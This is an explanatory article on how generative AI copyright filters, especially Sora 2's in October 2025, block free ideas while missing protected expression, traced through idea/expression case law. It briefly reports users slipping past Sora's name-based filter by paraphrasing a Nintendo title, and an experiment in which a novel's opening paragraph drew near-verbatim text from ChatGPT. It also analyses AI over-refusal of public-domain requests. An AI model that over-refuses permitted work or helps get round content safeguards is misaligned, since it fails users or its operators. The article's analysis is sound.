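# Drawing the line between blocking a protected expression and blocking an idea

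## How filters come to block ideas

Companies that run generative AI systems usually limit the text, images, sound or video those systems can produce. A filter is any step that blocks or alters a request or an output, including a refusal by the model itself. Some filters guard against harm, for instance by stopping sexual images of real people. Others protect material that somebody owns, such as a film character or the lyrics of a song. "Restricted content" is whatever a system has to withhold for either reason. Both kinds of filter often react to a theme, a name or a character type that only resembles restricted content. Copyright law has dealt with a similar problem for more than a century, because it protects the form an author gives to an idea but leaves the idea free for everyone to use. OpenAI's video app Sora provides a well-documented case of a filter that did not make this distinction.

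### Sora 2 in October 2025

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a model that generates video with matching dialogue and sound effects, along with an app for using it. OpenAI had already chosen an opt-out rule for other people's characters. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report from the day before the launch, said that copyrighted material would appear in Sora videos unless its owner asked OpenAI to keep it out. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*, the studios heard of the plan only a few days ahead, and OpenAI accepted only individual requests, not blanket ones.

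Famous characters filled the app immediately. SpongeBob SquarePants appeared in police bodycam footage, and the model could produce full episodes of *South Park*, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI suddenly remembers that copyright law exists*. Disney wrote to OpenAI that Disney did not have to opt out to keep its rights. OpenAI switched to an opt-in rule three days after the launch, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*. In *Sora update #1*, its chief executive, Altman, promised rightsholders "more granular control over generation of characters", including the power to forbid it altogether. He also warned that some videos would get through that shouldn't.

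The Decoder reported that within about a day, users found that prompts naming *South Park* had been blocked. The Motion Picture Association, Hollywood's trade body, wanted more. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, insisted in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (6 October 2025) that OpenAI, not rightsholders, was responsible for preventing infringement.

Eight days after the launch, the filter was blocking much more than protected characters. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported refusals for Winnie the Pooh and Steamboat Willie, the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse, and described both as public-domain characters. A request for Dracula hanging out in Paris returned the error "This content may violate our guardrails concerning similarity to third-party content."

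The public domain consists of works, or parts of works, that are not under copyright in a given country. A. A. Milne's *Winnie-the-Pooh* (1926) has been free in the United States since 2022, but in October 2025 it was still under copyright in Britain, where protection lasts for 70 years after the author's death and Milne died in 1956. Copyright also depends on the version, and Disney still owns its film drawings of Pooh, which are decades newer than the book. A model asked for Pooh might draw either version, so a cautious operator might have had some reason to hesitate over the request. There was less reason to hesitate over Dracula, because Bram Stoker's novel dates from 1897 and the request mentioned no film.

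It is unclear how often the app blocked material that was free to use. 404 Media quoted a user who complained of refusals on 90% of requests, in a Reddit thread with almost 300 replies. But much of what people did with Sora was generate famous characters, so an unknown share of those refusals was correct. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sora 2 Pro Moderation Block*, a user reported trying to make the same video three times from a nearly identical image. Two attempts worked and a moderation block stopped the third, so the system was inconsistent whether or not it should have allowed the video.

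Meanwhile, protected characters kept appearing after the tightening. TheWrap's reporter quickly got a dancing Godzilla, and then TIE Fighters from *Star Wars* chasing through a trench much like the Death Star's. Warner Bros. Discovery complained to OpenAI that *Rick and Morty* characters were on the platform despite the guardrails. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* reported that the app refused a request that named a Nintendo game, then accurately recreated a game in the same series when the reporter alluded to it in other words.

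Disney at first objected to Sora but later agreed to license its characters for it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app* quotes an announcement that Sora would start generating videos with those characters in early 2026. On 24 March 2026, however, OpenAI said it would close the app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to scarce computing power and a narrower business focus, and does not mention copyright. The Disney deal reportedly fell through at the same time. The app and website closed on 26 April, and developers' access was due to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported a possible return. 杨 (2026) summarises that report for the Chinese news site DoNews in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, describing talks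 about handing Sora to a start-up co-founded by the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg. The start-up would turn Sora into a tool for professional film-makers. As of mid-October 2026 the two sides had not agreed on terms.

### The two errors

Copyright protects expression: the particular words, images, plot detail or character design in which an author has given an idea form. It leaves free the idea behind the work, meaning its theme, concept, facts, method or character type, and anyone may also use whatever is in the public domain. (The tests that courts use to tell the two apart are the subject of the next section.)

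A filter that is supposed to follow this rule can let restricted content through, which is a false negative, or block a legitimate request or output, which is a false positive. Counting correct blocks and correct approvals, there are four possible outcomes, and the Sora episode includes three of them.

| | The filter blocks it | The filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **The video would copy protected expression without permission** | Correct block: a request for an episode of *South Park* | False negative: the TIE Fighters that TheWrap's reporter obtained |
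| **The video would use only free material** | False positive: 404 Media's Dracula in Paris | Correct pass: a vampire of the user's own design, in Paris |

The rows depend on the video and the law, while the columns depend only on what the filter did. Someone therefore has to sort the refused requests into the two rows before a count of refusals, however large, can show that a filter is too strict. The lower left cell also assumes that the model would have drawn a vampire from Stoker's description or from stock vampire traits. If it would have drawn the Dracula of a recent film, the block would belong in the cell above.

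Over-refusal is similar to a false positive, but it is judged against the system's own policy. It means blocking a request or output that the policy, correctly applied, would allow. That policy may be stricter than copyright law. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) stated, for example, that the app would block attempts to generate music that imitates living artists or existing works. Copyright covers existing works, but a musician's general style is closer to an idea. That policy allowed the app to block a song in a living artist's style, so doing so was not over-refusal, though a critic could still object that the policy restricted something the law leaves free. The complaint about Dracula does concern over-refusal. Altman's post promised control to rightsholders, and nobody holds rights in Stoker's count, so on any natural reading of that policy the app should have made the video.

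OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a safety report published on launch day, covers both errors. Its "not_unsafe" score measures how effectively the app's safeguards stop unsafe content, and its "not_overrefuse" score measures how well they avoid blocking harmless content. The safeguards scored roughly 95% or better on both in six categories, including self-harm, extremism and sexual content, but none of the categories concerns copyright. The card also predates the October tightening, so it provides no evidence about the filter that blocked Dracula.

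### Where a filter sits and what sets it off

A filter can work at three points. It can check the prompt before the model starts, which is quick and takes little computing power, but there are only words to check because the video doesn't exist yet. It can be built into the model through training, so that the model declines certain requests or steers away from certain results. Or it can check the output, after the system has used the computing power to make it. For Sora 2, OpenAI filtered both prompts and outputs. Classifiers (models trained to sort content into categories) screened the input text and images, and further checks, including a model trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, examined the finished video.

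A concept-level filter, whether it checks prompts or outputs, reacts to a theme, a name or a general likeness rather than to a match with specific restricted content. For example, a filter with a list of forbidden words might refuse any prompt that contains "Dracula", whatever the user wants Dracula to look like. An output check that blocks every cartoon mouse with round ears is just as crude. A more specific filter would compare each frame with reference drawings of one particular mouse and react only to details specific to that design.

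Sora's refusals are fairly good evidence that its copyright filter depended heavily on names rather than concepts. A title triggered a block, but a roundabout description of much the same content did not. A check on the finished video, if one ran for copyright at all, should have caught the second attempt as easily as the first. The Dracula refusal fits too, because the name was the only thing in that prompt that could point to a third party. OpenAI did not publish how the filter worked. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), which appeared the day before the company announced the closure, mentions scans of prompts, frames and audio transcripts but does not explain how the app judged similarity to somebody's character.

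OpenAI had ordinary reasons to build the filter that way. 404 Media calls keyword refusal the simplest and cheapest method of moderation, and says detecting images after generation is more effective but more expensive. OpenAI was also in a hurry, and a company can extend a list of names over a weekend. Most of the pressure was to block more. Disney and Universal had sued the image generator Midjourney that June, and letting Pikachu through could lead to a lawsuit, while blocking Dracula led to an angry post on Reddit. An operator in that position will tend to accept many false positives to avoid one false negative, and may not count the false positives at all.

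### Why one filter makes both errors

A filter that wrongly blocks a lot of content can still fail to stop infringement. Sora was both too strict and too lax in the same week. This happens because filters test for likeness to restricted content, which is easy to detect but is not what the rule forbids.

Suppose a filter scores every prompt from 0 to 1 for its likeness to known characters and blocks everything at or above a cut-off. In this invented example, "Dracula in Paris" scores 0.8 because it names a famous character, though one who is free to use. Another prompt describes a protected cartoon character without naming it, and the model will draw that character exactly, but the prompt scores only 0.4. A cut-off of 0.6 makes both errors, blocking Dracula and allowing the cartoon. Lowering it to 0.3 blocks the cartoon but also Dracula, while raising it to 0.9 allows Dracula but also the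 cartoon. Whenever a free item scores higher than a restricted one, every cut-off produces at least one error, and any cut-off between the two scores produces both kinds. Moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other, so a designer who wants to reduce both has to change what the score measures.

Checking the finished video would help with this example, since the cartoon character would be visible, but some of the facts that decide whether to block it are in neither the prompt nor the picture. One is the age of the design. The Mickey of 1928 and the Mickey of a recent film look much alike, but only the first is in the public domain in the United States. Another is which features a design shares with its genre, as a vampire shares a cape and fangs with other vampires. The third is permission. Under Disney's licence agreement, the same Sora video of a covered character would have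 gone from forbidden to allowed between one month and the next, but a filter that scored only likeness would have given it the same score on both dates.

Many famous characters are old, and older characters are more likely to be in the public domain. A filter that blocks famous names will therefore reliably stop Dracula but miss a recent, little-known character that is still under copyright.

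## Separating an idea from its expression

OpenAI's app refused a request for Dracula in Paris but drew TIE Fighters, so its filter was not separating what copyright protects from what it doesn't. Judges make that distinction in almost every infringement case. They have no formula, but since an 1879 bookkeeping case they have developed several methods that a filter designer can borrow.

### The rule and the reasons for it

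In 1859 Charles Selden copyrighted *Selden's Condensed Ledger, or Book-keeping Simplified*. The book explained a system that gave the same results as double-entry bookkeeping but fitted the business of a day, a week or a month onto one page or two facing pages. Blank forms with ruled lines and headings showed how to use it. A man named Baker later sold account books on a similar plan, but arranged the columns differently and used different headings. Selden's estate sued him and won, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), Justice Bradley distinguished the book from the method it taught. The copyright stopped others from printing Selden's explanation, but they could still keep accounts by his method and rule whatever lines it needed.

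Bradley gave two reasons. The Patent Office examines an invention before granting a patent, but nobody checks whether a book's contents are new before its author gets a copyright. If copyright also covered the method, authors would get monopolies without that check, which Bradley called "a surprise and a fraud upon the public". Covering the method would also defeat the purpose of publishing a useful book, because readers could not act on what they had learned. Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, adds a constitutional reason. The Supreme Court relies on the distinction between ideas and expression, and on the fair use defence, to keep copyright from violating the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. A private company does not violate the First Amendment when its filter blocks an idea, but its users still lose access to something that copyright law leaves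 free for anyone to use.

Bradley's reasoning did not extend to ornamental designs or to pictures that appeal to taste, because "their form is their essence". This exception matters for image generators. A drawing of a cartoon mouse, for example, contains no method that the public might want to use.

Congress put the rule into the Copyright Act of 1976. Section 102(b), in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, denies protection to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however an author describes or illustrates it. According to the legislative history on Digital Law Online, Congress meant the section neither to enlarge nor to shrink what copyright already covered, so the older cases still count. Other countries follow much the same rule. Article 2 of the 1996 Copyright Treaty of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property,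 extends protection "to expressions and not to ideas". Facts are free as well. The model jury instruction in the Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* (2024) gives the example of names and addresses in a telephone directory. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, and so Hollywood.)

### Hand's levels of abstraction

Selden's idea was a method and his expression was a book about it, so the two were fairly easy to separate. Stories are harder because the plot runs through the whole text. American lawyers still start from Judge Learned Hand's account of the problem in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York.

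In Anne Nichols's very successful comedy *Abie's Irish Rose*, the son of a devout Jewish widower secretly marries an Irish Catholic and introduces her to his father as Jewish. The father arranges a Jewish wedding, during which the bride's father, just as fierce about his own religion, arrives with a priest. Both fathers disown the couple. At Christmas about a year later, each comes to see the grandchild. They discover that there are twins and make peace.

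Universal's film *The Cohens and the Kellys* also has a Jewish father, an Irish father and a secret marriage, but its two families are poor neighbours who already hate each other. The Jewish father inherits a fortune and moves into a large house, then learns that the money belongs to the Irishman. He walks through the rain to hand it over, and the two men agree to share it and go into business together. Religion plays no part in the story, and the grandchild has almost nothing to do with the reconciliation.

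Hand observed that any play fits many descriptions, which become more general as they leave out more of its events. The most general may only state what the play is about, or give its title. At some point in this series, copyright no longer protects what is described, because otherwise the playwright could stop other people from using her ideas.

To apply this to two works, one looks for the most detailed description that fits both. Hand found that the play and the film shared only an outline in which two fathers, one Jewish and one Irish, quarrel, their children marry and start a family, and the fathers reconcile. He thought this outline could no more be owned than that of *Romeo and Juliet*. Nichols lost even though he was willing to assume that she had invented all of it and that Universal had taken it from her. So a concept-level filter cannot be justified on the grounds that a theme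 is recent or that everybody knows whose it was.

Nichols had also given the court a chart of the emotions that her characters shared with Universal's, such as love, anger, anxiety and disgust. Hand found the words too general to be of any use. The Jewish father in her play is devoted to his son, while Universal's shows affection for his daughter only once, but the chart listed both as love. A concept-level filter makes the same mistake when it reduces both a request and a protected novel to "wizard, school, villain" and finds that they match, because any two works match if the labels are general enough.

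The film was also silent. Litman (2015) argues in *Silent Similarity* that modern readers of *Nichols* overlook the problem behind most of these early cases: how a work made entirely of pictures could infringe one made entirely of words. Image generators raise this problem again. A filter that compares a generated picture with a character in a novel has no shared words to count, so it has to compare descriptions of the two, and the result depends on how detailed those descriptions are.

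### Three steps for comparing two works

Hand explained where to look for the line but gave no procedure for finding it. His old court, the Second Circuit, set one out for software in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). Altai had copied about 30% of its program OSCAR 3.4 from ADAPTER, a part of Computer Associates' scheduling program. That version infringed, and Altai no longer contested the award of $364,444. It had since rewritten the program as OSCAR 3.5, which contained none of the copied code, but Computer Associates complained that the new version's structure was still too close to that of its own program.

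The court had to decide whether the two structures were substantially similar, meaning alike enough in their protected elements to count as infringement. The Second Circuit recommended three steps:

1. **Abstraction.** Describe the program at every level, from single instructions, through the modules they form, up to the program's overall purpose.
2. **Filtration.** At each level, take out whatever copyright does not cover. That means ideas and public-domain material, along with unavoidable forms and stock elements (merger and scènes à faire, which the next section explains).
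3. **Comparison.** Compare only what remains with the other program, and consider how important the copied part is to the work as a whole.

OSCAR 3.5 did not infringe. The order of the steps matters. Suppose a protected vampire film has ten notable features and a generated video shares eight of them, so a direct comparison makes the video 80% similar. Seven of the shared features are stock ones, such as the cape, the fangs and the castle. Filtering those out leaves three features that belong to the film, and the video has one of them, so the similarity that counts is one in three.

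The Second Circuit also rejected an easier approach, which another appeals court had used in an earlier case about software for dental laboratories. That court had treated a program's overall purpose as its one idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. The Second Circuit objected that a program contains many ideas, at many levels of generality. The same is true of films. If the only idea in *Star Wars* were "an adventure in space", Disney's copyright would cover desert planets and wise old teachers.

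Butler (1992) complained in *Pragmatism in Software Copyright* that the opinion setting out the three steps "fails to establish a coherent doctrine", and the judges themselves admitted that the limits of protection for program structure were not completely clear. The steps give a court a procedure, but the court still has to judge at each level whether an element is an idea. American courts also have no single test for novels and pictures, although they generally agree that similarity in unprotected elements does not count toward infringement.

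### Thin and thick protection

How close a copy has to be to infringe depends on how much of the original is left after the filtering. Thin protection covers only near-identical copies, while thick protection also covers looser imitations. In *Mattel v. MGA* (2010), a case about dolls, Judge Alex Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit wrote that a film about an alien attack gets thick protection because people can make one in countless ways, while a painting of a red ball on a blank canvas gets thin protection because there are only a limited number of ways to paint it.

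The same court considered glass sculptures of jellyfish in *Satava v. Lowry* (2003). The sculptor could not own the idea of a jellyfish inside clear glass, or its tentacles, bright colours and upright position, because these features come from how jellyfish look and how glass artists commonly work. He kept a thin copyright in details such as the particular curls of the tentacles, which protected him only against virtually identical copies. Lemley cites "virtual identity" as the standard courts apply whenever the range of protectable expression is narrow.

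A filter that uses one similarity cut-off for all works ignores this difference. A score of 0.7 might indicate infringement of an animated film but not of a glass jellyfish sculpture. The designer therefore needs to know how much of each work is original to interpret a score, and a list of titles doesn't contain that information.

### Characters

Characters are the hardest case for a filter because copyright can protect them apart from any particular picture or sentence. Hand thought this possible in 1930, though he knew of no case that had decided it. He wrote that if *Twelfth Night* were under copyright, a rival could infringe by imitating Sir Toby Belch closely enough, but not merely by including a riotous knight who disturbs a household. A vaguely drawn character gets less protection.

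The modern test comes from a case about cars. Mark Towle built replicas of the Batmobile from the 1966 television series and the 1989 film and sold them for about $90,000 each. Judge Ikuta (2015), in *DC Comics v. Towle*, held for the Ninth Circuit that the Batmobile was a character and that Towle had infringed DC's copyright in it. Under her test, a character from a comic book, television programme or film has to meet three conditions:

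- It has physical as well as conceptual qualities.
- Its traits are consistent enough that people recognise it as the same character whenever it appears.
- It is especially distinctive and contains some unique elements of expression.

A magician in standard costume does not meet the third condition. The Batmobile met all three because of its bat-like appearance, crime-fighting role and up-to-date weapons.

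A character can be protected even if its appearance changes. Ikuta cited with approval a ruling that protected Godzilla because, whatever the design, it is always a gigantic, fire-breathing, prehistoric dinosaur alive in the modern world. That description is fairly high in Hand's series, and it is not obvious why a giant fire-breathing dinosaur is expression when a riotous knight is an idea. Rulings like this give some legal support to a concept-level filter. A filter that looked only for copies of known Godzilla drawings would miss pictures that a court might well find infringing.

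In *Petition for Writ Towle v DC Comics*, Towle's lawyers argued that the decision gave characters broader protection than any other federal appeals court allowed, and that the judges never examined whether his cars copied anything protectable. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016. But when the Ninth Circuit applied the test in 2025 to Eleanor, the car that thieves keep trying to steal in the *Gone in 60 Seconds* films, it held that Eleanor was not a protected character.

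A character can be partly free of copyright. Leslie Klinger was editing a book of new Sherlock Holmes stories when Arthur Conan Doyle's estate demanded a licence fee. By then the copyright on most of the original stories had expired in the United States, but ten late ones were still protected. The estate argued that Holmes was a complex character whom Conan Doyle didn't finish developing until the last story, so the whole character should stay under copyright until that story's copyright expired. Judge Richard Posner rejected this in *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate* (2014). He ruled that anyone could use Holmes and Watson as they appeared in the stories that were out of copyright, and that the copyright on the late stories covered only the original features they added.

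Such features can be very hard to detect. In 2020 the estate sued over the film *Enola Holmes*, alleging that its Sherlock showed a warmth he had acquired only in the late stories. A filter enforcing that claim would have had to block a kind Holmes while allowing a cold one. The parties ended the case before any judge ruled on the claim, and the last of the stories entered the public domain in the United States in 2023.

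The copyrights on different parts of Winnie-the-Pooh also expire at different times. E. H. Shepard's ink drawings entered the public domain in the United States along with the 1926 book, while Tigger, who first appeared in a 1928 sequel, followed in 2024. Disney's protected design, a smooth yellow bear in a red shirt, dates from a 1966 film, but a merchandiser had already put Pooh in a red shirt in the 1930s.

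A filter that checks only the name can't distinguish a request for Shepard's bear from one for Disney's, because both bears have the same name. It has to allow both requests or block both, and either choice is wrong for one of them. Changing the list of names can't fix this. A user might add "as in the 1926 illustrations", but that helps only if the filter checks the extra words and the model follows them. Conversely, a drawing of Disney's bear is still Disney's if a user calls him Bernard.

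Names are also a poor test in law. Lemley notes that the US Copyright Office does not register names, titles or short phrases. (Trademark law may separately protect a name as a sign of who made a product.) A name filter therefore uses something copyright does not cover to predict what the model will draw. For a recent character who exists in only one version, that prediction may be quite good.

### Style

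Copyright law mostly leaves an artist's style free for others to use. In *Dave Grossman Designs v. Bortin* (1972), an American court explained that Picasso could hold the copyright in his Cubist portrait of three women, but any other painter could paint three women in the Cubist manner as long as they did not copy Picasso's particular version. In its 2024 report on digital replicas, the Copyright Office likewise declined to recommend new protection for artistic style.

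But style can still count as evidence when someone has copied other things too. Saul Steinberg drew a *New Yorker* cover in which a few Manhattan blocks take up most of the world. In 1987 a federal court in New York held that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed it. Anyone could use the idea of a city-dweller's lopsided map, but the poster also reproduced details of Steinberg's buildings and streets. The judge treated the similar style as part of the expression. The phrase "in the style of Steinberg" is therefore a weak reason to block a prompt, but if the output shows the same street corner with the same buildings, the similar style strengthens the case against it.

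### A young wizard at a boarding school

Harry Potter is a useful example because its premise is general and the books are detailed. J. K. Rowling's first novel appeared in 1997 and is still under copyright. The table applies Hand's series to possible outputs of a text generator, starting with the most general.

| | What the output contains | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A young person discovers a hidden gift | Free: a theme |
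| 2 | A young wizard goes to a boarding school for magic | Free: a premise and a character type |
| 3 | An orphan with unkind relatives learns that he is a wizard, makes two loyal friends at the school and fights the man who killed his parents | Probably free: an outline made of common parts |
| 4 | The boy also has round glasses and a lightning-shaped scar, a talking hat assigns pupils to four houses, and they play a team sport on broomsticks | Protection plausibly begins here |
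| 5 | A retelling of the first novel scene by scene, in new words and with new names | Almost certainly protected |
| 6 | The first chapter, word for word | Protected |

Rowling could not have owned the premise of a school for magic even if copyright covered premises, because earlier books had used it. A boy attends a school for wizards in Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea* (1968), and Jill Murphy's *The Worst Witch* (1974) takes place at a boarding school for witches.

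A court has also considered how much detail others may freely reuse. The estate of Adrian Jacobs claimed that Rowling's fourth novel had copied his short book *Willy the Wizard*. In both books a wizard enters a competition, works out in a bathroom what the main task is, and then must rescue hostages. In *Allen v. Scholastic* (2011), a federal judge in New York dismissed the claim, finding the two works very different and the shared elements too general to protect. The three similarities seem damning in a summary because it leaves out nearly everything else in both books, as Nichols's chart of emotions did.

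The scar, the hat and the broomstick sport are different because they are specific and appear together. None of them is very distinctive alone, and anyone may write about a boy with round glasses. Together they identify one character in one world, and a court would probably find that character distinctive enough to protect. If someone added the glasses to a story, then the scar, then the hat, no single addition would obviously make the story infringing.

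A filter that blocks "wizard school" works at the second level, so it blocks every story about a school for wizards, including any that Le Guin's might inspire. A filter that looks only for copied sentences works at the sixth level and misses the retelling. To follow the law, a filter has to distinguish the third level from the fourth, and neither keyword matching nor text matching can do that.

The levels describe outputs, and a prompt may be at a different level from its output. Lemley reports an experiment he and several computer scientists ran with ChatGPT in 2023. A general request for a story about children at a wizarding school produced little that resembled Harry Potter. When they supplied the novel's first paragraph and asked for a story that began with it, the model continued with several pages of the book almost verbatim. Newer models may behave differently, but the experiment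 suggests that blocking the general request would have prevented very little copying.

### Objections to the distinction

The best-known objection to separating ideas from expression comes from Hand himself, who wrote, "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." Thirty years later, in a case about fabric patterns, he still thought courts would have to decide each case individually. If he was right, nobody can turn the distinction into a rule for a machine.

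Marquette Law School's *Learned Hand* (2018), a blog post subtitled "You're Reading Him Wrong", attributes part of Hand's lasting popularity to how well such aphorisms suit a sceptical age. The *Nichols* opinion is less sceptical than its famous sentence suggests. Hand went on to say that the line would seem arbitrary wherever a court drew it, but that this was no excuse for not drawing it. He also had no doubt which side the case before him fell on. Many cases are easy even when the boundary is uncertain, and Dracula in Paris is one of them. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for a filter than for a court, because a judge has both works in full and months to think, while a filter has seconds and may have only a prompt.

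Judge Lewis Kaplan, in *Mannion v. Coors Brewing* (2005), thought the distinction between idea and expression broke down in visual art. A photographer's idea is partly to show a subject in a particular way, so the same lighting or angle could equally count as idea or expression. He preferred to ask directly whether two photographs were substantially similar in their protected elements. That is probably a good question for an image filter too, but someone still has to decide which elements are protected.

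Lemley raises a newer objection, arguing that generative AI strains both the distinction between ideas and expression and the test of substantial similarity. A person who asks for a painting of a comet over a beach at sunset contributes an idea. The model supplies the colours, composition and brushwork, which copyright exists to reward. Current American law does not accept the model as an author, and the user cannot own the idea. The Copyright Office refused to register one image whose maker had revised his prompt more than 600 times, partly because he would not give up his claim to the parts the AI had made. Lemley expects any copyright in such works to be thin.

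Lemley argues that generative AI makes similarity poor evidence of copying. Courts often infer copying from the likeness between two works if the defendant could have seen the earlier one. But suppose two strangers each ask Midjourney for an impressionist picture of penguins having a picnic on a beach. They may well get similar pictures without seeing each other's, because they had the same idea and used the same model. Copyright allows independent creation even of an identical work, so courts can't infer copying from that likeness. Lemley would have them look harder at whether the defendant had access to the plaintiff's prompt.

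Lemley acknowledges that other scholars disagree with parts of this. Dan Burk regards AI as a tool like a paintbrush or a saxophone, which would make a human the author and preserve the old distinction. Lemley thinks this underestimates what AI systems already do. Christopher Buccafusco denies that independent creation really happens and attributes most apparent cases to unconscious copying. Lemley answers that unconscious copying by an AI cannot explain its output. He also discloses that he represents Stability AI, which makes an image generator, in copyright lawsuits.

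Lemley is mainly writing about who owns works that people make with AI, and how an owner could prove that another user copied one. Most copyright filters protect older works by human authors, and the distinction between idea and expression still applies to those works as it always did. Rowling wrote her own sentences, regardless of what produced the copy. Coincidence is also a weak explanation when a model trained on thousands of pictures of a cartoon character draws that character exactly. The objection is stronger when the protected work was itself made by an AI generator. If a company put the penguin picture on its list of restricted content, a filter that blocked similar pictures would mostly stop other people from using the same idea.

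## Setting aside stock elements and unavoidable forms

A court that follows *Computer Associates v. Altai* removes unprotected elements before comparing two works. Facts and very old material are fairly easy to recognise. The doctrines of scènes à faire and merger deal with harder cases. Scènes à faire are elements that are standard in a genre or follow from a setting, and copyright does not protect them. Under merger, copyright does not protect an expression if there are only one or a few ways to express the idea, because owning the expression would then mean owning the idea.

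### A church in a storm

James M. Cain published the novel *Serenade* in 1937. A year later he sold Universal a different story, which the studio turned into the film *When Tomorrow Comes*. Cain sued over a sequence in which two lovers take refuge from a storm in a church. *Serenade* also put a couple in a church during a storm, and the sale had not covered that book. The screenwriter admitted reading the novel when it came out but denied copying it.

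In *Cain v. Universal Pictures Co.* (1942), the church scenes in both works included piano playing, a prayer and hunger. Judge Leon Yankwich found these details "inherent in the situation itself" and called them scènes à faire, which brought the term into American copyright law. The French theatre critic Francisque Sarcey had used it in the nineteenth century for a scene that the audience expects.

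Yankwich thought incidents such as playing the piano were inevitable once a writer had placed two people in a church during a big storm. That seems too strong, since the characters could wait out the storm without playing. Under Sarcey's meaning, which fits the case better, a stock element is one that audiences expect and writers readily think of, even if a story could do without it.

The judge also had a simpler reason for ruling against Cain. He had read the book and watched the film, and he could not imagine an ordinary viewer connecting the two scenes. The film's couple spend a chaste night in the choir loft, while the novel's scene in front of the altar was so sensual that he declined to describe it. Like Hand in *Nichols*, he distrusted comparisons made through general labels. Labels such as "couple, church, storm, piano, prayer, hunger" would fit both scenes despite these differences.

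### The last voyage of the Hindenburg

The German airship *Hindenburg* exploded over Lakehurst, New Jersey, on 6 May 1937, killing 36 people. In *Who Destroyed the Hindenburg?* (1962), A. A. Hoehling blamed Eric Spehl, a crew member who had died in the fire. He suggested that Spehl built a bomb from dry-cell batteries and a flashbulb to please his girlfriend, a suspected communist. Ten years later Michael Mooney published a book with the same saboteur and acknowledged taking some details from Hoehling's book. Universal bought the film rights to Mooney's book. In its 1975 film, the bomb is planted by a crew member called Boerth, who has an anti-Nazi girlfriend.

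Hoehling sued, listing 266 alleged instances of copying in the book and 75 in the film. The trial judge assumed that the defendants had copied him and that the works were substantially similar, but still dismissed the case without a trial because copyright protected nothing that the works shared. Chief Judge Irving Kaufman (1980) agreed in *Hoehling v. Universal City Studios, Inc*, writing for the Second Circuit.

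The sabotage plot was an interpretation of history, so others could use it even if Hoehling had thought of it first. Spehl's age and birthplace were facts, as was the story that a crew had once smuggled monkeys onto another airship. The remaining elements were a scene in which the crew drink in a German beer hall before the voyage, greetings such as "Heil Hitler", and the German national anthem. Kaufman classed these as scènes à faire, meaning elements "indispensable, or at least standard, in the treatment of a given topic".

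The words "at least standard" matter for a filter. A director could easily make a film about the *Hindenburg* without a beer hall scene, so a filter that exempted only indispensable elements would block that scene.

The ruling is less helpful for fiction. Kaufman gave later authors wide freedom to reuse theories about real events, and noted that ideas and expression are especially hard to separate in fiction. If Hoehling had made up the airship, the saboteur and the girlfriend for a novel, a detailed retelling of his plot might well have infringed. A filter therefore needs a way to identify whether a source is history or fiction, because the shared plot alone doesn't show this.

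### Contest rules and jewelled bees

Frank Morrissey owned the copyright in the rules of a sweepstakes that used entrants' social security numbers. He testified that he had mailed the rules to Procter & Gamble with an offer to sell. The company then ran a sweepstakes for its Tide detergent, and the first rule was almost the same as his. Both versions told entrants to print their name, address and social security number on a boxtop or plain paper, and allowed anyone without a number to use that of an immediate family member living with them. Procter & Gamble had added little except its brand name and a postal address for requesting the rules.

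In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble Company*, the trial court thought a contest rule too simple to contain any original authorship. Chief Judge Aldrich (1967) disagreed, because the company's own evidence showed that people could word it in other ways. Morrissey still lost, because there were so few ways to word the rule that someone could copyright them all and stop everyone else from running the contest. Aldrich would not treat copyright as "a game of chess in which the public can be checkmated", so he refused to protect even the first wording rather than wait until only one was left. Procter & Gamble could use Morrissey's wording even if it had copied him deliberately.

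The leading case on pictures and objects concerns Herbert Rosenthal Jewelry's copyright in a gold pin shaped like a bee, with 19 small white jewels on its back. Edward and Lucy Kalpakian sold twenty or more bee pins, in three sizes and with nine to thirty jewels, and Rosenthal objected to the whole line. The trial judge repeatedly asked Rosenthal's lawyer how anyone could put jewels on a bee pin without infringing. The lawyer eventually admitted that he couldn't think of a way, though he said he was not a jeweller.

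In *Herbert Rosenthal Jewelry Corp. v. Kalpakian*, Judge Browning (1971) ruled for the Kalpakians even on the assumption that they had copied Rosenthal's jewelled bee pin. They said they had worked from real bees and published pictures. Browning doubted that they could have put Rosenthal's very successful pin out of their minds, but he found the pins no more alike than any two jewelled bees had to be. Because he could not separate the idea from its expression, he would not bar others from copying the expression. Like Bradley in *Baker v. Selden*, he relied on the contrast with patents, which lasted 17 years while Rosenthal's copyright could last 56. He did not think Congress meant to give anyone the whole trade in jewelled bees on those terms.

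One can object that the result depends on how the judge describes the idea. Merger looks absurd if the idea is a pin, which can take many forms besides a bee, but unavoidable if the idea is a bee with exactly these 19 jewels in exactly these places, which can be made only one way. Nothing in the pin determines which description is right. Browning more or less conceded this, suspecting that in close cases judges decide the outcome first and then call something an idea. He chose his description by asking how much business the owner could shut others out of.

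Anyone can ask a filter's designer the question the trial judge asked the lawyer. If the designer can't describe a jewelled bee that the filter would allow, the filter is blocking the idea of a jewelled bee.

### A blue vodka bottle

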